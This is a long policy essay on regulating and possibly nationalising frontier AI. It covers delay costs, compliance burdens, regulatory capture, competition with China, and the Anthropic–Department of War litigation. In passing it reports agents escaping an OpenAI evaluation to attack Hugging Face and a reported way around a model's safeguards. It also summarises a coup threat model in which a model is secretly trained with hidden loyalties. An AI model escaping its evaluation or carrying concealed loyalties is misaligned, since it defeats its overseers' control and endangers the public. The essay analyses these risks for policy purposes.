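A regulator who does not understand a technology may forbid the wrong thing. Schlott's *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* quotes a conversation in which the entrepreneur and computer scientist Oren Etzioni says he is "terrified" of the democratic process when it regulates something people do not understand. He still agreed with his opponent, Max Tegmark, that AI should face some regulation.

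Narayanan and Kapoor give a more specific version of this worry. If a law labels hiring a "high-risk" use of AI, it puts the same burden on a program that rejects applicants as on one that turns scanned CVs into text, although only the first can keep someone from getting a job. Rules on models have a similar problem. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the sender is running a sales campaign or a phishing attack. A developer that made the model refuse would annoy honest marketers, while an attacker could split the job into harmless-looking requests. Spam filters and secure browsers work better against phishing because they operate where the attack arrives.

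This is a strong argument for regulating uses when the danger comes from a user. It applies less well to the July attack on Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI's own evaluation, before any customer or product was involved. Only the developer could have stopped the agents from getting out. Developers also don't fully understand their own models, so some of what regulators don't know is not known by anyone. That favours rules that produce information, which Narayanan and Kapoor support, over rules that assume officials already have it.

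### Delayed benefits, and the nuclear power comparison

Every safety review delays a model's benefits. Suppose a new model would bring society $200 billion a year more in benefits than the previous model, but releasing it carries some risk of the $5 trillion disaster in the earlier example. A review is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk enough to outweigh the benefits lost during the delay.

| Length of review | Benefits lost | Fall in risk needed to break even |
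|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $16 billion | 0.33 percentage points |
| 90 days | $49 billion | 0.99 percentage points |
| 1 year | $200 billion | 4 percentage points |

If the initial risk is 1%, a year-long review delays more benefit than the harm it prevents, even if it removes the danger completely. A 90-day review that removed the danger completely would barely be worthwhile. These figures are hypothetical, and Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the exercise because nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities. But a supporter of long reviews has to believe either that the risk is large or that the model's extra benefits are modest.

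Nuclear power is the usual example of benefits lost to fear. Winter and Bullock write that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people whom cheaper nuclear energy would have saved. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimates that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths from 1971 to 2009, based on the electricity that reactors generated and the death rates of the fossil fuels that would have replaced it. As a check on Winter and Bullock's figure, the same method implies that a tenth more nuclear electricity would have saved roughly 180,000 more people.

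Estimates of the harm done by regulation and public opposition are much less certain. *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (Lang, 2017) estimates that up to 9.5 million deaths could have been avoided if the fast construction and falling costs of the industry's early years had continued until 2015. This is best read as an upper limit, because few industries keep up their early growth for half a century, and high interest rates and slow growth in electricity demand also hurt nuclear construction. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2019) has better evidence for a narrower question. It uses hourly data on power plants to estimate how Germany would have generated electricity if it had kept the reactors it closed after the Fukushima accident. It finds that coal and gas filled much of the gap, and that the extra pollution killed about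 1,100 people a year.

The German result shows that a cautious decision can kill people whom the debate about it never mentions. Its numbers do not carry over to frontier AI, because coal smoke has a known death rate, while no one has measured how many people die when a model arrives three months late. The delay might not cause any deaths, since medicines already wait for other approvals. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, predicts in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025) that AI will speed up drug discovery while the US drug regulator's backlog reaches a record. If he is right, reforming drug approval would save more lives than releasing models faster.

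Much of the public turned against nuclear reactors because of accidents, including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. A comparable AI accident could lead to stricter regulation, so opponents of safety rules, and an AI industry that wants light regulation in 2035, have a reason to prevent one.

Some rules speed up the adoption of a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the US law of 2000 that made electronic signatures valid, which helped online commerce, and the federal drone rules of 2016, after which the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly. Companies may hold back from AI because they don't know who is liable when it fails, and a clear rule would settle that.

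### Compliance costs

Many compliance costs are nearly the same for every company, so they burden small companies most. Suppose a law requires $20 million a year of audits, legal work and reports. That would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $20 billion, but half for a start-up that brings in $40 million.

The best evidence on such effects comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps, and that new app releases fell by half in the following quarters. They estimated, using a model of how apps enter the market and find users, that consumers' gains from apps would fall by about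 a third in the long run. Most new apps fail, but nobody can tell beforehand which will succeed, so releasing fewer apps also means fewer successful ones. These findings put numbers on the effect Thierer describes, although the estimate leaves out whatever people gained in privacy.

Investors seem to have reacted too. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jia, Jin and Wagman compared funding for young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the law. Relative to the United States, the number of deals a week in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average deal size by 39.6%. The comparison may overstate the loss, because an investor who moved money from Berlin to Boston would lower the European figure and raise the American one. It also covers only the first months, when uncertainty about the law was greatest.

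Large suppliers did relatively well. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology services that more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the law took effect, the websites used 15% fewer of these services for visitors from the EU, and concentration among the suppliers had risen by 17%, which mostly benefited Google and Facebook. Most of this change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising.

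Frontier AI differs from all three settings in who has to comply. The GDPR applied to millions of businesses, including individuals whose apps earned nothing. A law covering only the few companies that can afford to train a frontier model would not apply directly to such small developers, and an audit costs little compared with a training run. The GDPR results are more relevant to rules that affect everyone who builds on a model. If a government banned open-weight models, for example, thousands of start-ups would have to pay a large developer for access or close.

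Exemptions for small companies can discourage innovation. In France, many labour rules start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2021) used administrative records and patents to show that the share of French firms that innovate drops sharply just below that threshold. Those firms also increase innovation less when demand for their products grows. Apparently they see little point in an invention that would push them over the threshold. The economists estimated that the rules act like a 2.5% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by about 5.4%.

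A law that exempts AI companies with less than $500 million in revenue creates a similar threshold, and a company at $480 million might delay a product or sell itself to a larger rival. But few frontier developers would limit their growth to stay exempt, because their revenue can double within a year and $20 million of compliance would cost a company at the threshold 4% of its revenue. The French study also found that almost all the lost innovation was incremental, and that the rules had little effect on radical inventions. If the same is true of frontier AI, the main loss would be modest products from mid-sized companies.

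### Captured regulators and rules that stay

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, and it can happen without bribery. The economist Alfred Kahn, quoted by the R Street Institute, explained in 1971 that an agency responsible for an industry's performance depends on the existing companies to deliver it, and so begins to treat their interests as the public's.

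Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled US airline routes and fares. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications to start scheduled airlines and granted none. Kahn decided that only abolition would help, and Congress deregulated air travel in 1978.

Vice President JD Vance sees a comparable danger in AI companies that ask for regulation. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* quotes him calling the requests "a bit of a Trojan horse". The airline case applies best to licensing, because a licensor decides who may enter the market, just as Kahn's board did. A duty to report incidents gives officials far less to offer companies. They can still go easy on a company they know well, but they can't keep a new rival out. People who worry about capture and people who worry about accidents could agree to start with disclosure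 and leave the market open to new companies.

Rules can also stay in place after the reasons for them are gone, because companies, lawyers and officials adapt to a rule and then defend it. Ball cites California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier AI safety that set thresholds by the computing power used in training. He thinks those thresholds were out of date before the governor vetoed the bill.

The US government has reversed such mistakes before. In the 1990s it restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and a later change in executive policy undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But the reversal took years, and AI companies may not be able to wait that long.

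Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI restrictions to grow. If training keeps getting cheaper, a government that relies on keeping models scarce has to control more and more people to get the same effect. They ask supporters of restriction whether they would stop at restricting open-weight models, requiring approval for each release, or limiting where researchers may travel. A regulator with this much control over what models may tell people could also abuse it, and the danger is greater when the state owns the developer.

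They also argue on principle that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict freedom because of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would therefore demand more justification when a government acts on predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause it, or bypasses the usual legislative process. Washington's restrictions on frontier models in mid-2026 had all three features. But the principle is harder to apply when one side's freedom puts other people at risk. Nobody asked for Hugging Face's consent, for example, and it could reasonably reject OpenAI's belief that its own test environment was secure.

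### The China argument

If the United States restrains its developers and China does not, American rules might change only which country builds the most powerful AI. The R Street Institute adds that the United States became a technological leader through open competition, so copying central control would give up its advantage. Winter and Bullock, who favour more preparation by government than Thierer does, also doubt that limits in democracies alone would make a catastrophe less likely, since authoritarian states would continue developing AI.

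How much the United States can restrict AI development without falling behind China depends partly on the size of its lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The estimate, now nearly a year old, uses an index of test results, so it provides little evidence about unreleased models or how well each country's army and companies use the models they have.

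Rules that slow research threaten the average American lead of seven months over Chinese developers more than rules that only delay releases. A 30-day review before each release would delay public access to each model by a month, but the delays wouldn't add up if the developer continued its research during the review. A rule that slowed research by 20% would set American developers back 7.2 months over three years, enough to erase the lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. They might slow down too, because they learn a good deal from American models and would have less to learn from.

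China's own record weakens the argument further. It requires approval for many public AI services and has still stayed within months of the frontier, so such licensing is evidently compatible with fast progress, at least for a country that is catching up.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there is a race to cut safety. They compare AI with nuclear power instead of nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs, but no country gained by building less safe reactors than its neighbours, because an accident would mostly hurt its own people. They apply this comparison only to accidents in the use of AI, not to military systems or cyberattacks. An AI agent that escapes onto the internet doesn't stay near home the way most reactor damage does, so the comparison covers fewer cases now than when they made it in 2025.

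The small gap also weakens the case for some restrictions that people defend as a way to beat China. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if rivals can match a dangerous capability within months, keeping it scarce gives the government only those months, which it should use to prepare defences.

### Does the case assume that AI stays weak?

Winter and Bullock think that support for a hands-off policy usually depends on doubt about how powerful AI will become, even if supporters don't mention that doubt. They ask readers to imagine a market where anyone could buy nuclear weapons. Even people who believe that governments overregulated nuclear power would want a law against that. If transformative AI had comparable military uses, some regulation would be unavoidable, and a government that hadn't prepared would probably regulate badly.

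Narayanan and Kapoor openly accept that this description fits them. They reject scenarios in which AI suddenly becomes vastly more capable. In Asterisk, they agreed that their view would have failed if "strong AGI" arrived within the next decade. They and their co-writers define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything a top human can do at a computer, but faster and more cheaply. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk given two days before the attack on Hugging Face began, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, and that he wasn't losing sleep over self-improving AI.

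His critics think such a break is likely enough to plan for. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes, among other things, the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that policymakers can give speculative risks a low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when more research could show that it is zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements ruled it out. The example partly supports their critics, since the astronomers treated a 2% chance as a reason to take more measurements immediately.

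Thierer's position depends less on a forecast. He would allow development by default, unless someone makes a compelling case that it would cause serious harm. This leaves open who has to be convinced and how much evidence is enough, and the evidence could come too late if a danger appears suddenly. Although a hands-off policy is weak if AI becomes powerful, some restrictions could still be unwise. Officials would know less than developers, and if only one developer were licensed, it would be an attractive target for thieves.

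### What would change a defender's mind

Some defenders of a small government role have named the evidence that would change their minds. Ball opposed SB 1047 because he thought the models of 2024 could not yet reason well enough to make catastrophic misuse a near-term danger. He publicly promised to reconsider if models could check their own work and backtrack from mistakes. OpenAI then released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. After testing it for a few weeks, Ball decided it was the advance he had described, and he later supported SB 53, California's narrower successor bill. He could change his mind quickly because he had named a capability he could test himself.

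Narayanan discussed his own conditions with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who expects faster and more dangerous progress. In Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), he gave or accepted three:

- In cybersecurity, attackers gain more than defenders as models improve. This would suggest to him that there is a level of capability at which developers should consider slowing down.
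- A randomised trial shows that AI can talk ordinary high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan would still rather control the materials, but could then see a case for some kind of pause, provided that open models were not just as capable.
- AI companies start to defer to their own systems across broad areas of work, for example by letting them lead teams, approve purchases and move large sums of money.

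The July attack is relevant to the cybersecurity condition but does not meet it. One successful attack shows what offensive agents can do, but not how many attacks automated defences stop, and the balance between attack and defence depends on both. Narayanan wants regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like the Cyber Grand Challenge that the US military's research agency held in 2016. Their results over time would show which side was gaining.

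Outsiders cannot check the condition about deference without the companies' internal records. Cotra fears that developers will use AI mostly for their own research, so that the rest of the world sees little change until very capable systems suddenly arrive. Narayanan told her that evidence of broad deference would substantially change his views, and he strongly supports making companies disclose it. He considers disclosure a much lighter burden than restrictions on open models, and asks why anyone would demand those restrictions before securing disclosure.

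## Should the state own or run frontier AI development?

Nationalising AI developers means transferring their ownership or operating control to the state. In the summer of 2026, Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, all raised the possibility of some public ownership, though in very different amounts. Other proposals would give the government control without giving it shares in the companies.

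### Who would own, decide and pay

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known account of a single government-led project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the US government would bring the leading developers' research under the national security state by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could safely handle superintelligence. The companies might keep their shareholders and take part through defence contracts or a joint venture. But the core researchers would move to a secure site, and major decisions would go up a chain of command to the president.

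A public shareholding is a much smaller change. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take shares. Under one plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a Public Wealth Fund, while Anthropic was not taking part. Altman later suggested that each leading company donate a 5% stake, according to a Financial Times story summarised in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Sanders wants the public to hold 50%.

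A shareholder's control depends on the votes attached to its shares. A government with 5% of the votes can raise objections at the annual meeting. With exactly half, it can block any ordinary decision and needs only one other shareholder's support to pass its own. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions two variants that separate money from control. Non-voting shares would pay citizens part of the profits without giving officials a say, and a "golden share" would let the government veto decisions that threaten public safety, even if it owned almost no other shares.

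Others want the state to build its own AI without taking over private developers. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal of Vanderbilt University propose that the government regulate private AI companies like utilities and acquire its own computing power, staff and models so that it doesn't depend on contractors. The security expert Bruce Schneier has argued since 2023 for a public option, meaning a publicly run model that anyone can use and whose design citizens can inspect and influence. Switzerland has had something close to this since September 2025, when two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model with published training methods. Apertus was well behind the frontier, but a public model doesn't have to be at the frontier to give people the kind of alternative Schneier proposes.

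The last possibility, usually called soft nationalisation, is state control through contracts, security rules and orders, without ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how it could grow in stages. Officials first use tests and reports to see what companies are doing. They then set conditions on releases and on who may use a model. Later they run classified versions, direct some of a company's computing capacity and give the company priority for chips and power. A takeover would become a serious option only if all this failed or a crisis struck.

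| Proposal | Who owns the developer | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single government-led project | Possibly still private investors | Officials, up to the president | Mostly taxpayers |
| Public shareholding | Private investors and the state | Management, unless the state's shares carry enough votes | Existing shareholders if the shares are a gift; taxpayers if the state buys them |
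| Public developer beside private ones | A public body | Its board, under rules set by the legislature | Taxpayers, and perhaps users |
| Soft nationalisation | Private investors | Management, within limits that officials set | Investors for compliance; taxpayers for what the state buys |

The United States has gone furthest with the soft approach. The Biden administration's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the national interest, to make developers report their safety tests. Trump revoked that order on taking office, but in mid-2026 his officials went well beyond reporting requirements by restricting frontier models. The Cairo Review says Amazon's cloud division had reportedly warned them of a way around the safeguards in Anthropic's Fable 5, and that Anthropic thought the flaw too limited to justify broad restrictions. Nobody had settled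 beforehand who would make the final decision. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, and The Cairo Review interprets this as contingency planning.

### What ownership would add

Aschenbrenner's main argument is about security. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model's weights gets the benefit of years of research without having to do it, and companies are poorly equipped to prevent the theft. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) supports part of this argument. It concluded that protection against the most capable states was not yet possible and would require help from the national security community.

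Governments can help protect AI developers without owning them, though. If three developers each had a 10% chance a year of losing their weights to a foreign intelligence service, and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 27%. Government protection that halved each company's risk would cut this to 14% without a merger. A merger without the extra protection would cut it to 10%, because there would be one target instead of three, and both measures together would cut it to 5%. But the merged project would be a more attractive target, since a single theft would expose everything. If the extra attention from spies tripled its risk, the merger would no longer help. Governments also lose secrets. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had taken the background-check records of about 21.5 million people, and the next year an unknown group began publishing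 hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA).

Ownership is better at stopping a domestic race. In the earlier example of two competing developers, someone who controlled both would rather slow down and earn $100 billion in total than race and earn $40 billion. A 5% stake changes nothing, because each company's managers still face the same choice. A public developer adds another competitor, even if it can go more slowly. The state can end the domestic race only by controlling all the leading developers, and even then development slows only if the state wants it to. A government that worries most about China might go faster.

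In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalization on grounds of accountability. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control while other people's jobs, freedom and lives are at stake. Voters can remove a president but not OpenAI's Sam Altman. But voters can only judge what they know about, and a military project would probably classify its capabilities, accidents and internal disputes. The public might then learn less about frontier AI than it does from companies that want customers.

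The remaining argument is that the public should share in the gains. Half of a $1 trillion company would be worth about $1,450 to each American, and 5% about $145. If the fund paid out 3% of its value annually, the 5% stake would bring each person a little over $4 a year. These sums would grow if AI took over much of the economy, which is the scenario supporters have in mind.

The government already has a claim on AI companies' profits through the 21% federal corporate tax. If a company paid out all its after-tax profit, a 5% stake would raise the public's share from 21% to about 25%, and a 50% stake would raise it to about 60%. Congress could get the same money from a higher tax. One advantage of shares is that their value can rise for years before a company reports any taxable profit. But owning them also gives the government a reason to regulate the company leniently. If the government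 owned half of a $1 trillion developer, a safety rule that cut the developer's value by a tenth would cost the government $50 billion.

### The Manhattan Project and the Tennessee Valley Authority

The usual model for a single project is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme to reach human-level AI first. Kim's model for public control of AI is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). In the 1920s Congress refused to let Henry Ford take over a government dam and factories on the Tennessee River, and in 1933 it created the TVA, a public corporation, to develop the river and sell its power.

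| | Manhattan Project | TVA |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $2 billion by the end of 1945, or a little under 1% of that year's national output | About $1.2 billion of federal money in the power system by 1959; bonds and electricity sales since then |
| Staff | Around 130,000 at the peak in 1944, mostly employed by contractors | 28,000 in design and construction at the peak in 1942; roughly 10,000 employees now |
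| Secrecy | Most workers did not know what they were making, and few members of Congress did | Public accounts, prices and board meetings |

A project that took the same share of today's American economy as the Manhattan Project did would cost something like $270 billion. That might pay for a good deal of computing power, but it wouldn't buy the leading AI companies. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone are worth at least $2 trillion. The Manhattan Project didn't have to buy out an existing industry. The president probably could not seize the companies without Congress either. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from taking over the steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it.

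Despite the Manhattan Project's secrecy, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviets tested a close copy in August 1949. The project did hide the bomb from American voters and from Truman, who was fully briefed only after he became president. A government AI project that repeated this would greatly weaken the argument that state control makes AI development accountable to the public, without providing the security that Aschenbrenner wants.

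The TVA was far more open, but a public owner can be careless too. In December 2008 a dyke at its Kingston power plant failed and released more than a billion gallons of coal-ash sludge. A separate board doesn't guarantee independence either. In 2025 Trump dismissed several members of the TVA's board, leaving it without a quorum. A public AI developer on the TVA model would need stronger protection from presidential interference if citizens were to trust it with questions they wouldn't want the president's office to read.

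### Researchers, rivals and a single bet

Many people who build frontier models could leave if the government took over. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just under $200,000 a year, far below what leading researchers earn, and some researchers object to military work. The Manhattan Project largely avoided the pay problem by hiring through universities and companies, and an AI project could do the same. Moral objections would be harder to overcome, because the war against Hitler gave physicists in 1943 a reason to join that AI researchers don't have today.

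A single project might also choose the wrong technical approach, with no competitor to show that another works. A well-funded project can reduce this risk by trying several approaches at once, as Manhattan Project engineers did when nobody knew which method of enriching uranium would succeed. But even with parallel teams, a single project would leave customers who dislike its model, price or politics with no other company to go to.

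Other countries would also react to a state-run project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that a Manhattan Project for AI would push China to respond with espionage, sabotage or worse, because Beijing could not safely wait for an American monopoly on superintelligence. A huge guarded site would also be easy to find. The Cairo Review argues that milder measures already have some of this effect. Chinese analysts treat the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers inside the NSA, as proof that American developers belong to a military programme. American analysts see Chinese developers in much the same way.

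This argument is strongest against a secret project and barely applies to a public option like Apertus. It also applies to private development when the gap between countries is large enough, since the Chinese government would also fear an American company with superintelligence. Nationalising that company may mainly remove doubt about whether it would follow the US government's orders.

### Would state control make a coup easier?

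People who try to seize power normally need help from many others. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep working, and enough of them have to stay quiet. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. They describe three ways in which it could happen:

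- A head of state or company replaces staff with AI systems built to obey that leader, whatever the law says.
- Someone inside a developer trains a model to serve them secretly. The hidden loyalty survives when the army or civil service adopts the model, or when the model helps to build its successors.
- A small group gets sole access to much better AI for strategy, hacking or weapons design, and nobody else can match it.

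A single national project makes the first and third easier for whoever leads it. It puts the best systems under one chain of command, and its secrecy means fewer people would notice a change in what the models will do. Private ownership doesn't remove the danger, because a chief executive could try the same things with less legal authority but perhaps less supervision. Forethought's researchers include company leaders among those who might. Their remedies don't depend much on who owns the developer. They want models that refuse to help with a coup regardless of who asks, outside audits for hidden loyalties, and access to strong capabilities for several institutions that can check one another.

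By this standard, a public developer alongside several private ones looks better than a single national project or a single dominant company. The public developer gives legislators and courts advice that the market leader doesn't control, and private companies can still refuse a government order they think is wrong. This conclusion rests mostly on reasoning about systems that do not exist yet, since no coup has depended on AI. The nearest real test of a company's ability to refuse came in early 2026.

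### How the Department of War tried to compel Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

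Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously and that surveillance law was written before AI changed what is possible. Starting in December, he negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary who later joined the Super Intelligence Force. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract permit any lawful use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 pm on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic refused, the department would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to guard against hostile sabotage of military technology, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, and the second treated it as essential to national security. Hegseth never used the act against Anthropic, so no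 court has had to decide whether it gives the government that power.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, though some had six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Michael wrote a four-page justification on 2 March, the next working day, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

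Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws. The two cases have had opposite results so far.

- In California, Lin blocked the measures provisionally in March and ruled against the government on most claims on 27 August. She found that it had punished Anthropic for its criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation did not meet the legal definition and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company.
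- In Washington, the federal appeals court refused to suspend the designation on 8 April. On 25 September it upheld the department's action under the other law by two votes to one, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

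The two decisions can be reconciled because they apply different laws. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she saw no sign that Anthropic was one. The law in the Washington case covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product. Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He thought the law applied because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the dissent of Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". For now the department may remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work,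 but it can't impose the wider boycott.

An army can't plan around a tool that might refuse a lawful order, and Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. But nothing in the record supported the department's original fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change it during an operation. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The government's lawyers later dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. The department and its cloud suppliers test every new version before they use it, and nobody explained why those tests would fail to catch tampering. If the department wanted a different supplier, it could have ended the contract, as Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do.

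A government can put strong pressure on a developer without owning it, even as a modest customer, because it can threaten the developer's business with most of its large customers at once. Anthropic's government contract was worth up to $200 million over two years. If the measures returned, the company expected to lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone, because other customers that work with the military would leave.

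Even so, Anthropic did not give in. It had other customers, private investors and access to the courts, and staff of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on its side. The government also wanted its products. Within weeks of the designation, officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model, and the NSA had reportedly begun to use it. The department had another supplier within hours of the break, when OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. That deal reportedly included safeguards too, though Amodei dismissed them as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Competition between developers therefore helped both sides, letting Anthropic refuse and the government buy elsewhere.

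In a nationalised project, Hegseth would not have needed an ultimatum, because he or the president could have ordered the restrictions removed. Any objection would have come from employees the government could dismiss. Supporters of democratic control may think this is right when the use is lawful. Someone worried about an AI-assisted coup would see it as the strongest reason to keep development out of the government's hands, since no independent developer could refuse.

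### How China steers private developers

China's leading developers are also mostly private companies, but Beijing rarely has to confront them publicly. The Cairo Review calls Beijing's approach "state steering". One part of it is the approval that many public AI services need before launch. State-owned companies are also building large computing platforms, and the current five-year plan has the government buying and leasing computing power, so officials influence who gets it. Public agencies and state firms are important customers, and government planners tell them where to adopt AI. Party organisations and informal guidance cover much of what the written rules leave out.

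Small shareholdings can add to this. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. The stake was a fifth the size of Altman's proposed gift but came with a board seat, which shows that the terms attached to a share can matter more than its size.

Government steering can delay a developer's work. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei instead of Nvidia's. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, and the model was late. Beijing had a good strategic reason to want independence from American chips, but DeepSeek knew better which chips worked.

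It is harder to establish how closely these developers work with the Chinese army. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that they are deeply involved in military work. A senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's armed forces, but gave little evidence that outsiders could check. American policymakers should therefore not assume that every Chinese developer is already an arm of the military, or that a developer could refuse to become one.

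The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider a takeover only in unusual conditions, such as a war over Taiwan, a serious AI accident, or an indispensable company that resists guidance. Even then, it expects Beijing to first tighten licences, place party officials deeper inside the company, and take control of its computing power. These measures would give Beijing most of the benefits of ownership, with less risk that the best engineers leave.

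## Why is it hard to write detailed rules for AI in advance?

A government that leaves AI development to private companies can still control it through rules. But a detailed rule has to specify what it covers, how officials measure that and which harm it should prevent, and legislators usually have to settle all this years before the rule takes effect. Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which is known as the pacing problem. LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues report in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI* that the computation used to train AI systems has doubled roughly every six months since 2010. At that rate, it grows more than a thousandfold in five years. The European Union needed more than five years to get from its draft AI Act to the power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

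### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him on this point: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the harms are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive.

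Faster lawmaking would solve the pacing problem but not the dilemma, though that essay treats them as more or less the same problem. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would keep up with technology but still not know what to put in the law.

Frontier AI fits the first half of the dilemma well, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. The second half, that a technology is hard to control once it is widely used, is starting to apply too. Even Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products gave some agencies six months to phase them out. Nobody can recall every copy of a model once its developer publishes the weights.

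Critics think the dilemma makes control look harder than it is. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews several decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the dilemma is real but often manageable. A new technology can cause harm in a familiar way. Regulators could limit air pollution without understanding every new factory process, because they knew what came out of the chimney and what it did to people. They began regulating cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, but they did catch up. In aviation and nuclear power, the risks were hard to calculate, but a small number of competent operators could build in several layers of protection.

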